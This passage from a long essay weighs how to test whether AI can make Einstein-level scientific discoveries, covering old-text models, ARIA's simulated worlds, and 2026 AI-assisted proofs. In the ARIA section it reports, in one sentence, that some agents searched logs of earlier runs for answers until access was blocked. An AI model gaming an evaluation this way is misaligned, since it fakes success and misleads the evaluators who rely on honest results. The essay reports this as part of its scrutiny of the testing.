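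Later stages of training can also leak modern knowledge into a model. Levine and colleagues used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to teach Talkie to hold a conversation, but they also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its replies. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in modern-style lists. A modern grader might also reward modern ideas. Newer software for reading scanned pages causes a similar problem when it inserts modern facts into the transcription, as it sometimes does.

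Leaks can only help a model, so they cast doubt on a success but not on a failure. If a model did produce general relativity, the testers would need to search its training data for the theory's vocabulary and for explanations of its central ideas. Confirming that the model can't identify Roosevelt wouldn't be enough, because later physics could have leaked into the training data even if later politics hadn't.

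### Hints

A prompt can give away the answer even if the training data doesn't contain it. When Hla described the lift to Machina Mirabilis, he supplied the thought experiment that Einstein had to devise himself. If the model had then arrived at the equivalence principle, it would have shown only that it could finish Einstein's argument after being given the start.

Some hints in a prompt are harder to notice. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that physicists thought carried light waves, and detected no such motion. A modern writer might summarise this as "experiments show that there is no ether", but many physicists of the time, including Michelson, didn't draw that conclusion. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink in their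 direction of motion by just enough to hide the ether's effect. A prompt should therefore report what the instrument measured and leave the interpretation to the model.

Even the choice of experiment gives the model a hint about where to look. To avoid this, historians could list puzzles from journals of the period, including many that never led to a discovery. The model would then have to identify which ones mattered.

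*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) raises a more general concern about attempts to rediscover known laws. The designers know what they are looking for, so they may unconsciously build it into the program or the way they represent the data. The paper concludes that a system that rediscovers a known law won't necessarily be able to contribute new understanding. Keeping the chosen discovery secret, as the protocol does, would help, but designers could still guess that general relativity is a likely candidate.

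### Too little text for a strong model

The most capable language models learn from far more text than survives from before 1911. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, which they think would be enough for a model like the original ChatGPT of 2022. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A 1911 cutoff would leave even less text. Einstein also published his early papers in German, so a mostly English collection like Talkie's would lack some of the most important physics.

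Much of the old text is also in poor condition. In controlled experiments using the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

To see how much the old text limited Talkie, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing, but on text from the web. Talkie did worse on average. Removing questions about things nobody knew in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy.

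A discovery test needs a twin like this as a control. If a modern twin trained on the textbooks can't work through general relativity, nobody should expect a model of the same size to invent it. By the usual rule of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, Talkie's training took roughly 2 × 10²² operations, about a fifteenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3, which Murati compared to a toddler. Machina Mirabilis has only a quarter of Talkie's parameters.

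A small model's failure is therefore almost no evidence about larger ones. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that a frontier-sized model with a 1900 cutoff could discover relativity. If the larger model could, one the size of Machina Mirabilis would presumably still fail at least 99.9% of the time. If the larger model couldn't, the small one would always fail. The small model's failure should therefore lower the 50% estimate by less than 0.03 percentage points. A success would be much more informative, if the testers could rule out leaks and hints.

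Developers may find ways to train stronger models on old text. They could add more languages, transcribe the scans again, or use mathematics problems to teach the model to reason, since a computer can check the answers without revealing any later physics. They would have to make sure the problems contained only old mathematics.

### What would count as the same discovery?

The protocol requires a solution formally equivalent to the historical one. For general relativity, this could mean equations that give the same predictions in every situation. Partial success would be harder to grade. For example, Einstein predicted in a 1911 paper that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). This is about half what the full theory gives, because he had the equivalence principle but not curved space.

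Mercury's orbit is a useful test but doesn't settle the matter either. General relativity predicts that the orbit's closest point to the Sun advances on each revolution by an extra angle of

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

where *G* is Newton's gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the Sun, *a* half the long axis of the orbit and *e* a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 43 arcseconds a century, which matches the observations without any adjustable number. But Einstein announced this result on 18 November 1915, a week before he had the final equations. A model could reach the same stage and stop.

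Formal equivalence may be too easy a test for special relativity. Zahavy points out that Einstein's formula for time appeared in earlier work, where Henri Poincaré regarded the quantity it gives as a "fictitious time". Einstein's radical step was to say that this quantity was simply time. A model that wrote down the right formula but kept the ether would have the same mathematics and most of the same predictions, but few physicists would say it had made Einstein's discovery. Graders would need to decide beforehand whether they wanted the equations, the interpretation or both.

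### One discovery is a very small sample

Testing a model on a single discovery gives only one pass or fail. At 95% confidence, a model that passed could still have a true success rate as low as 5% across similar discoveries, and a model that failed could have one as high as 95%. If a model were tested on ten discoveries and failed every time, its rate would be below about 26% at the same confidence.

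General relativity is also an unusual case, because Einstein had little data to work from and the theory he replaced was not in crisis. Many other great discoveries started from abundant observations, or several people made them independently, as Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace did with natural selection. A model might be good at making discoveries like these and still be unable to make one like general relativity, the example Hassabis chose.

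Each new cutoff normally requires a new training run, so a larger sample is expensive. A developer could save money by training one model on texts in chronological order and pausing at several dates to test it. Testers should also count the wrong theories a model proposes. A system that proposes general relativity along with a thousand false alternatives has not discovered it in any useful sense unless it can also identify the right one.

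Failing the test would not count against a claim that a model is PhD-level, since hardly any trained physicists in 1911 came close to discovering general relativity either.

### Invented worlds and disguised problems

A tester can avoid the shortage of old text by testing models in an invented world rather than on a past discovery. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, tested current models this way. Its *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five laws that differ completely from those on Earth, and ARIA keeps the details private to keep them out of training data.

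In each world, an AI system called Albert has three to six instruments and up to 24 hours. Albert consists of several agents. One makes initial observations, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third chooses which hypothesis to test, and a fourth runs the experiment. They repeat this until Albert submits a theory. Language models then judge how many of the hidden laws the theory contains, and people checked many of these judgements.

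With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert found all five laws of chemistry and all but one of the causal relationships. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal relationship but only two laws of chemistry. With either model, it found at most three of the five laws in each of ecology, genetics and physics. Albert therefore found at most about 18 of the 25 laws with GPT-5.5 and 16 with Gemini.

ARIA's scoring is generous. It counts the best of three runs in each world, so a model with a 50% chance of finding a law on each run would get credit for it nearly 88% of the time. It doesn't penalize wrong laws, so models benefit from submitting every guess. In early trials, some agents looked for answers in the logs of previous runs, until ARIA blocked their access. Even so, the results are good evidence that language models can do more than repeat laws they have read about, because these laws weren't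 in any book.

The tasks are still easier than Einstein's in one important way, because Albert starts with the information that there are hidden laws to find and that its instruments are suitable for finding them. ARIA also worries that worlds made with the help of language models may suit language models. *AI-Newton* (2025) presents another system of this kind. It works on simulated experiments without any prior knowledge of physics, and has rediscovered Newton's second law and his law of gravity. The concern about designers who know the answer applies strongly here, because people also chose the symbolic language the system uses to express its laws.

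In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues disguised landmark results by rewriting them as puzzles without the usual technical terms, then asked models to solve them. A later version, *AInstein* (2025), takes its problems from papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference in 2025 and 2026. Twenty AI researchers took part in the evaluation.

This lets testers use the strongest models, but a disguise changes only the wording of a problem, so a model may still recognise its structure. For example, a model that had read Darwin would probably recognise natural selection in a puzzle about self-copying programs that compete for memory. Comparing the model's results on papers from before and after its knowledge cutoff would show how much this matters. The solutions in *AInstein* are also mostly ideas that nobody tested with experiments, and many sensible ideas in machine learning don't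 work.

Testing a model on a discovery that scientists have made but not yet published would avoid most of these problems. The model can be as large and modern as its developer likes, and the experts know the answer, but it isn't in the training data. One AI system has already proposed a hypothesis about gene transfer in bacteria that matched unpublished findings, although the scientists' earlier papers could have contained clues. However, such discoveries are rarely as important as relativity, and the few that are tend to be published quickly.

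### Do exams produce obedient students?

Some researchers already predict that today's models would fail an Einstein test. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, bases his case in *The Einstein AI model* partly on his own education. He was a top student who could guess what his examiners would ask. As a doctoral student, he was surprised to find that he was a mediocre researcher, because he struggled to question what he had learned.

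Wolf thinks AI developers are making the same kind of student. Tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath reward a model for finding answers that somebody already has, but a scientific revolution begins when somebody asks whether everyone is wrong. If current trends continue, he expects "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of Amodei's country of geniuses. He would test whether models can challenge their own training data, draw bold conclusions from small hints and ask questions that open up new research.

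His argument explains well why an exam score can't support an Einstein-level claim, but it is less convincing as a prediction about what models can do. He cites Einstein failing his first entrance exam for the university in Zurich, but Einstein was 16, younger than the usual candidates, and did very well in mathematics and physics. Being good at exams evidently didn't stop him from questioning them. Developers train models to be agreeable because customers want helpful assistants, but they could train a research model differently.

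Wolf wrote in 2025 that language models had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. Mathematical results from 2026 have made that claim outdated. However, he had predicted impressive proofs and said they wouldn't meet his standard. That standard is closer to inventing the game of Go than to playing a brilliant move, and almost no human scientist meets it either.

### Can a language model jump?

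Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in dividing reasoning into three kinds. *Deduction* is working out what follows from given rules, *induction* is finding a rule that fits many examples, and *abduction* is inventing an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that they are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produces new fundamental assumptions.

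The argument described in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* is about one kind of abduction: inventing an explanation that nobody has yet put into words. This is harder than choosing the most likely explanation from a list of known ones, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, which a model can already do.

Zahavy's main evidence is Einstein's route to general relativity. Machine-learning systems usually improve by reducing the error in their predictions, but Newton's theory had almost no error to reduce. A system designed only to fit the data would have explained the remaining error by adding the planet Vulcan, and would not have looked for a new theory. Einstein instead imagined what a person in a lift would feel. Zahavy argues that language models can't do this because they have words but no experience of the physical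 world. He suggests connecting them to simulations in which they could intervene, for instance by cutting the cable of a virtual lift.

Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915, and could also spot the conflict between Newton's absolute time and a constant speed of light. These concessions weaken his case, at least for Hassabis's version of the test. The equivalence principle was in print by 1911, so a sufficiently strong model could read about the jump that Zahavy thinks it couldn't make. The model would still need other assumptions, such as the idea that falling objects follow the straightest paths in curved space.

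The way Einstein made the discovery is also not necessarily the only way to make it. A contradiction between two successful theories can guide a search even when the data can't, and a system could look for the simplest set of assumptions that removes it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes Einstein as working much like this, starting from abstract principles of symmetry, looking for a theory that satisfied them and only then turning to observations. If that is right, a body may not be necessary. Zahavy's paper contains no experiment that could decide between the two accounts.

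An experiment by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gives Zahavy some support. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from the data but, according to 张, it came up with a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system instead of finding Newton's. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team asked only whether models had moved from prediction to understanding so far, not whether they could. The model also only predicted orbits. ARIA's results suggest that an agent that can write down an equation, test it on every system and discard it when it fails has a much better chance of finding the law.

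### Choosing which idea to pursue

Shalyt and colleagues at the Technion and MIT don't think creativity is what AI lacks. They sort discoveries in physics into three categories. Category A contains new solutions, predictions and devices, such as accurate weather forecasts. Category B contains new equations and laws, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Category C contains new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as calculus and general relativity. They find AI discoveries in categories A and B but none in C.

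They also think AI for physics is moving in the wrong direction. Human physicists moved from predicting patterns, as ancient astronomers did, to finding equations and then general principles. Early AI systems for physics searched for equations, but the most successful recent ones, such as the weather model GraphCast, predict very accurately without providing an explicit law.

Shalyt and colleagues write, "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space." It is harder to judge which new idea is worth pursuing. Great physicists seem to do this by an instinct that they seldom write down, so models have few examples to learn from. Training also pushes models towards answers that most people would accept, whereas Einstein worked for years on an idea that looked odd to others. Shalyt and colleagues would like systems that can keep pursuing an unpopular hypothesis while gathering evidence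 for or against it, and that use algebra software to check that each candidate theory is consistent.

This is the most persuasive of the three arguments, because it identifies a skill that neither exams nor ARIA's worlds test. The historical trend adds little to it. Shalyt and colleagues admit that the trend reflects what people chose to build, and accurate forecasts are worth a lot of money whether or not anyone understands them.

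The absence of Category C discoveries by AI is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people rarely make them. Suppose physicists make one per decade. Even if AI had matched the combined output of all human physicists for the past three years, there would be about a 74% chance that it had made none. Recognition can also take much longer than three years. One of their examples, Giorgio Parisi's theory of disordered magnets, dates from 1979, and he received the Nobel Prize in 2021 for his work on such systems.

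Scientific judgement may be easier for models to learn than expected. Although a physicist's instincts aren't written down, a model can learn which ideas succeeded from more than a century of papers. A developer could train a model only on literature up to 1950, have it predict which lines of research would succeed, and score its predictions against what happened. This would test judgement on thousands of small cases instead of a single famous discovery, though leaks of later knowledge into the training data would again be a problem.

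Shalyt and colleagues consider the possibility that physics has no more simple, testable theories to find, in which case neither people nor machines will produce another Einstein. They suggest checking this with artificial worlds and the 1911 test. If AI systems could find the hidden laws of those worlds and rediscover relativity, but still made no comparable advance in real physics, the reason might be that no such theories are left. ARIA's results don't yet support that conclusion, because both leading models missed at least two of the five laws in its simulated physics world.

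## Judging new discoveries made with AI

New discoveries are the most direct evidence for an Einstein-level claim, because a model can't have memorised a result that nobody had found before. They therefore avoid the leaks that make rediscovery tests hard to interpret. In 2026 AI systems made many discoveries in mathematics, including solutions to problems that had been open for more than a century.

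A correct solution still leaves open how impressive the model's part in it was. Five questions help to settle that:

1. Is the result correct, and who or what checked it?
2. Who chose the problem?
3. How much did people guide the work, including through methods they had already developed?
4. How many other attempts failed?
5. What does the field gain besides the answer, such as a method that others can reuse?

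### What Lean guarantees

Even experts can misjudge a proof. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) posted its model's attempts at ten research problems set by mathematicians. The company thought at least five were probably correct. It had also thought its attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis.

Many of the year's later results came with a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier theorems. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from what the code assumes, however long the proof is. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this is a far stricter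 test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing.

But the kernel doesn't check whether the theorem in the code is the one people care about. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, is about functions for which a certain quantity is a *non-zero* constant. If someone left out "non-zero", a function that sends every point to the origin would refute the misstated version. Lean would accept the refutation, but it wouldn't settle the real conjecture. An author can also add an assumption that contains the hard part of the problem, although Lean can list the basic assumptions behind a proof.

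People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, but they can skip the proof. This is easy when the statement is short. One October result about prime numbers has a nine-line statement that uses the standard definition from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) say they think this leaves little room for rigging. Statements about four-dimensional spaces need more definitions, so *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) begins with the question of whether the Lean statement matches the standard conjecture without hidden assumptions.

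Models can now translate written proofs into Lean, an ability that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) describes as changing mathematics. This makes proofs much easier to check, but it also means the same model may write both the proof and the formal statement, so a misunderstanding could affect both.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. In a grid with spacing 1, a point has only four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1 and gives about 6*n* pairs. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows like

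*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

where *C* is a constant. Since log log *n* grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that the same was true of every arrangement.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction has at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is tiny at any realistic size, but the conjecture was about what happens as *n* grows without limit. For a million points, *n*^0.014 is about 1.2, and if *C* were 1, the new formula would overtake the old one only when *n* had about 4.6 × 10³⁰ digits.

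Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. The number of neighbours at a given distance depends on how numbers factorise in this system. For example, 5 is prime among the ordinary integers but factorises as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) in the Gaussian integers. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce more unit distances. To show that suitable systems exist, it used infinite class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory that few people would expect to help with points on a plane.

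Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. People had also posed the problem, and OpenAI chose it as part of a collection of Erdős problems it was using to test the model. People seem to have contributed little else. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no separate system for searching through proof strategies. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how many problems in the collection the model failed to solve.

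In the companion paper, the mathematician Thomas Bloom asks whether people now understand discrete geometry better, and answers with "a moderated yes". He expects number theorists to try similar tools on other problems. Although the tools were old, the new connection can't have been easy to see, since Noga Alon of Princeton believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about this problem.

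### The Jacobian conjecture

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about functions that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much a function stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the function doesn't fold or crush space anywhere, so it is reversible near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial function reverses the whole function. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts that the famous mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner both published faulty proofs of the conjecture.

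The counterexample sends a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*u*, *v*, *w*), where

*u* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*v* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*w* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. Readers can check the three points by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also verified the map with Isabelle, another proof checker, on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

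Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) explains why the formula is so surprising. The Jacobian determinant of a map like this could have terms up to degree 18, so about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel out. The three degree-seven polynomials that make up the map have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each. A blind search would almost certainly never find a map that works.

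Mathematicians later worked out where the formula comes from, and Tao's explanation starts with factorising. The cubic *t*³ − 6*t*² + 11*t* − 6 equals (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3), so it is the product of a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, depending on which factor is the linear one. A function that multiplies the two polynomials sends all three pairs to the same cubic, so it isn't reversible. But it is reversible near any one pair, up to a change of scale, as long as the two polynomials share no root. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so it is still clear which root belongs to the linear polynomial.

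This function has the wrong number of dimensions. In Tao's set-up, its five inputs are the two coefficients of a linear polynomial and the three coefficients of a quadratic, and its four outputs are the coefficients of a cubic. Tao adds two conditions that each remove one input. The first fixes the scale and ensures that the linear and quadratic polynomials share no root. The second sets one coefficient of the cubic to 1, which also removes an output. The function then has three inputs and three outputs.

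The remaining inputs form a curved three-dimensional surface inside a five-dimensional space, but the conjecture is about ordinary flat space. Polynomial formulas can give every point on the surface three ordinary coordinates, which Tao calls a miracle. This works for only one of the essentially three ways to choose the condition on the cubic, and Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

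All this structure makes it unlikely that Fable found the formula by chance, but we can't tell from it how much of the structure came from the model. Ramos and colleagues note that Alpöge, in his announcement, credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. Alpöge had not published his prompts when Monash Lens described the result, so readers couldn't tell how far he had steered the model or how often it had failed. The later explanation was more useful to the field than the formula alone, because mathematicians can try to adapt it. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open.

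### How much people contributed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved that this can happen when a smooth external force acts on the fluid, and released a proof in Lean. The official problem allows such a force, but whether a fluid can break down without one is a separate question.

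People had already devised the main strategy. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the model used "forcing", an approach first developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been using the same approach, with help from AI, and had solved a related problem about the Euler equations. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI adopted the method after learning of their progress. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied using their prompts, models or proof, and said the company's own solution to the Euler problem was completely different.

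OpenAI's own account gives people a substantial role. *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that the company started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Such a rumour is useful because it suggests that current tools are strong enough. OpenAI then ran about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours, which amounts to about a hundred years of continuous work if all of them worked throughout. The result is still remarkable, but it is weaker evidence of what one model would do with the same equations and no hint about where to look.

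Human ideas were equally important to one of OpenAI's two disproofs of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. In December 2026 OpenAI's model found "exotic" spheres, which match it only continuously. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) recognised that one of the disproofs followed a programme Morrison had helped to develop. The disproof relies on "lasagna modules", which Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich.

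Only the other proof, which uses mathematical objects called monopoles, has a Lean version so far. Morrison joked that the lasagna proof might therefore be nonsense, and invited readers to have their AIs try to formalise it. The Lean proof establishes only that one exotic sphere exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that OpenAI's six papers argue that there are infinitely many.

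For the Riemann hypothesis, the guidance came during the work. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to *x* can differ from a standard estimate. The October result that Leech and colleagues described allowed an error of roughly *x*^(7/8), and the full hypothesis reduces it to roughly *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10¹⁶, those errors are roughly a hundred trillion and a hundred million.

Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and announced the proof on 20 November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he began the search in a simpler setting, then moved it to another where he thought he could combine two ideas. Claude contributed a crucial suggestion near the end of the argument. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the Lean proof the day after the announcement.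 The proof is very strong evidence of what an expert can do with a model, but much weaker evidence of what someone who didn't know where to steer the model could do with it.

### Answers that people can't yet read

The Riemann proof has about 17 million lines of code. Alpöge put its length at more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). A mathematician reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish it. Number theorists can now use the hypothesis as a fact, which is a large gain because many theorems depended on it. But Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported five days later that the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers.

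The *exponential time hypothesis* concerns satisfiability problems, in which a computer must decide whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* steps for *n* variables, so each extra variable doubles the work. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, summarises the hypothesis as the claim that the worst-case time is exponential. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof, an algorithm whose running time eventually grows more slowly than exponentially.

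Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the better version of the algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Szeider also found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound on running time than the one in the paper.

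*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the disproof therefore won't speed up any real computer and doesn't show that P equals NP. The disproof matters because computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. Those arguments now have a false premise, so researchers have to look for new arguments.

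### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October 2026, is the best evidence about failures. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Leech and colleagues give OpenAI's breakdown of those 372 problems.

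| | Problems | Share of those given |
|---|---|---|
| Given to the model | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases solved | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | about 38 | 1% |

Without the 4,000, a reader would see 372 successes and no failures. When OpenAI published ten results in August, Willison (2026) noticed that it said each had cost under $2,000 but not how many problems it had spent that much on without success. For October, Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 per result. If failures cost about as much as successes, the total spending comes to between about $1,100 and $11,000 for each of the 372, which is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary.

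Nobody had solved these problems before, so a 9% success rate is more impressive than it would be on an exam. A mathematician who solved even one of the most important problems would be famous for it. But the problems varied in difficulty, and about a third of the 372 results were only partial. OpenAI told reporters that almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

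OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two used. By 10 October, fourteen more proofs had needed repairs. These seventeen make up 2.4% of the manuscripts, which is a minimum because hardly anyone had read the rest. An error in one proof can also undermine others that rely on it. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release.

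Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, so more than half depended on human readers to check them. In *The Mathocalypse*, published a day after the release, Aaronson (2026) thought that almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by anyone. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture, but found the paper on it so badly written that she needed AI to help her read it.

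Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". That description is fair, because the field by then had several hundred answers but had only just started to find out which ideas in them were useful.

### Solving problems or posing them

Some mathematicians see originality in these results. The number theorist Arul Shankar concluded from the unit distance proof that models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas" and of carrying them out. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the October results worthy of a Fields Medal. People had solved one Millennium problem in the quarter of a century before 2026, and AI then helped solve two more within three months. If "Einstein-level" means able to solve problems that defeated the best mathematicians, AI has met the claim.

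The opposing view is that Einstein became famous for asking a question that hardly anybody else was asking. People had posed all six problems discussed here, the Riemann hypothesis as early as 1859. Posing a good problem can be as important as solving one. Subhash Khot won the Nevanlinna Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, largely for formulating the Unique Games Conjecture, which he had not proved, and showing what would follow from it.

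This is a sound reason not to credit models with posing great problems, but it doesn't show that they can't. OpenAI gave its model a list of problems to solve, so the model had no chance to choose an important question. In a fairer trial, testers would ask models for new conjectures and mix them with conjectures by mathematicians. Researchers who didn't know the source of each conjecture would then decide which ones to work on, and after a few years the testers could see which had led to useful results.

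Solving problems and inventing concepts also overlap. Einstein took the geometry of curved space from mathematicians, much as OpenAI's model took number systems from them for the unit distance problem. A hard problem can also force a solver to invent something. The Unique Games proof contains an error-correcting code that Moshkovitz called "completely new" and "alien craziness". If other researchers start using that code, it will count as a new concept. For now it is a promising exception. By contrast, the prime number result from October mainly made two existing methods work together.

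The other objection is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the October model might be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data, "with no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had revealed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. OpenAI's description of the procedure was vague, but the figure of 4,000 problems gives an overall failure rate of about 91%.

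Checking proofs by computer helps in two ways. During training, a developer can automatically reward correct proofs, so the model gets a great deal of practice with reliable feedback. After training, the user can discard the proofs that fail. A 9% success rate is excellent if a computer can check the proofs overnight. At the same success rate, if the outputs were hypotheses in biology that each took three months to test, a laboratory testing them one after another would need almost three years, on average, to find a correct one.

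The unit distance result weakens Marcus's suspicion a little, since OpenAI describes the model that produced it as general-purpose. But a general-purpose model can still be much better at mathematics than at everything else, and only results in other sciences can show whether this one is.

### Slower evidence from physics and biology

That evidence is much thinner. In *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), OpenAI reported that about 1.3 million people a week were using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, and that they sent 8.4 million messages. These figures measure use, and include messages that might lead to a discovery as well as requests to fix some code.

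Some of the mathematical results sound like physics, but we learn little about nature from them. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that the equations can predict an infinite speed. No real fluid can reach that speed, so the proof shows a limit of the equations. Another October result answers a question about quantum computers posed by Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg in 2007. Aaronson thinks it could have implications for decoding the radiation from a black hole, but only if somebody finds an efficient way to build a component the method needs.

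Hassabis's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, is biology's one undoubted AI success of Nobel rank. People chose that problem and designed the program for it, so the Nobel Prize rewarded their discovery more than the program's. AlphaFold also had unusually good data for training and testing. It could learn from the shapes of more than 100,000 proteins, which experimenters had spent decades measuring, and the organisers of a regular contest could compare its predictions with new shapes that laboratories had not yet published.

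Scientists could also quickly confirm the AI hypothesis about gene transfer in bacteria because they had already done the experiments. Most new hypotheses can't be checked against existing data in this way. This supports the view that AI has advanced fastest where results are easy to check, and it means that Amodei's forecast of Nobel-level research in several fields needs evidence from outside mathematics.

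The time it takes to test a theory also makes the shortage of discoveries in physics and biology hard to interpret. Einstein waited four years for astronomers to test general relativity by observing starlight, and physicists might need as long to test an equally good theory that a model proposed in 2026.

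## Scoring the forecasts that have come due

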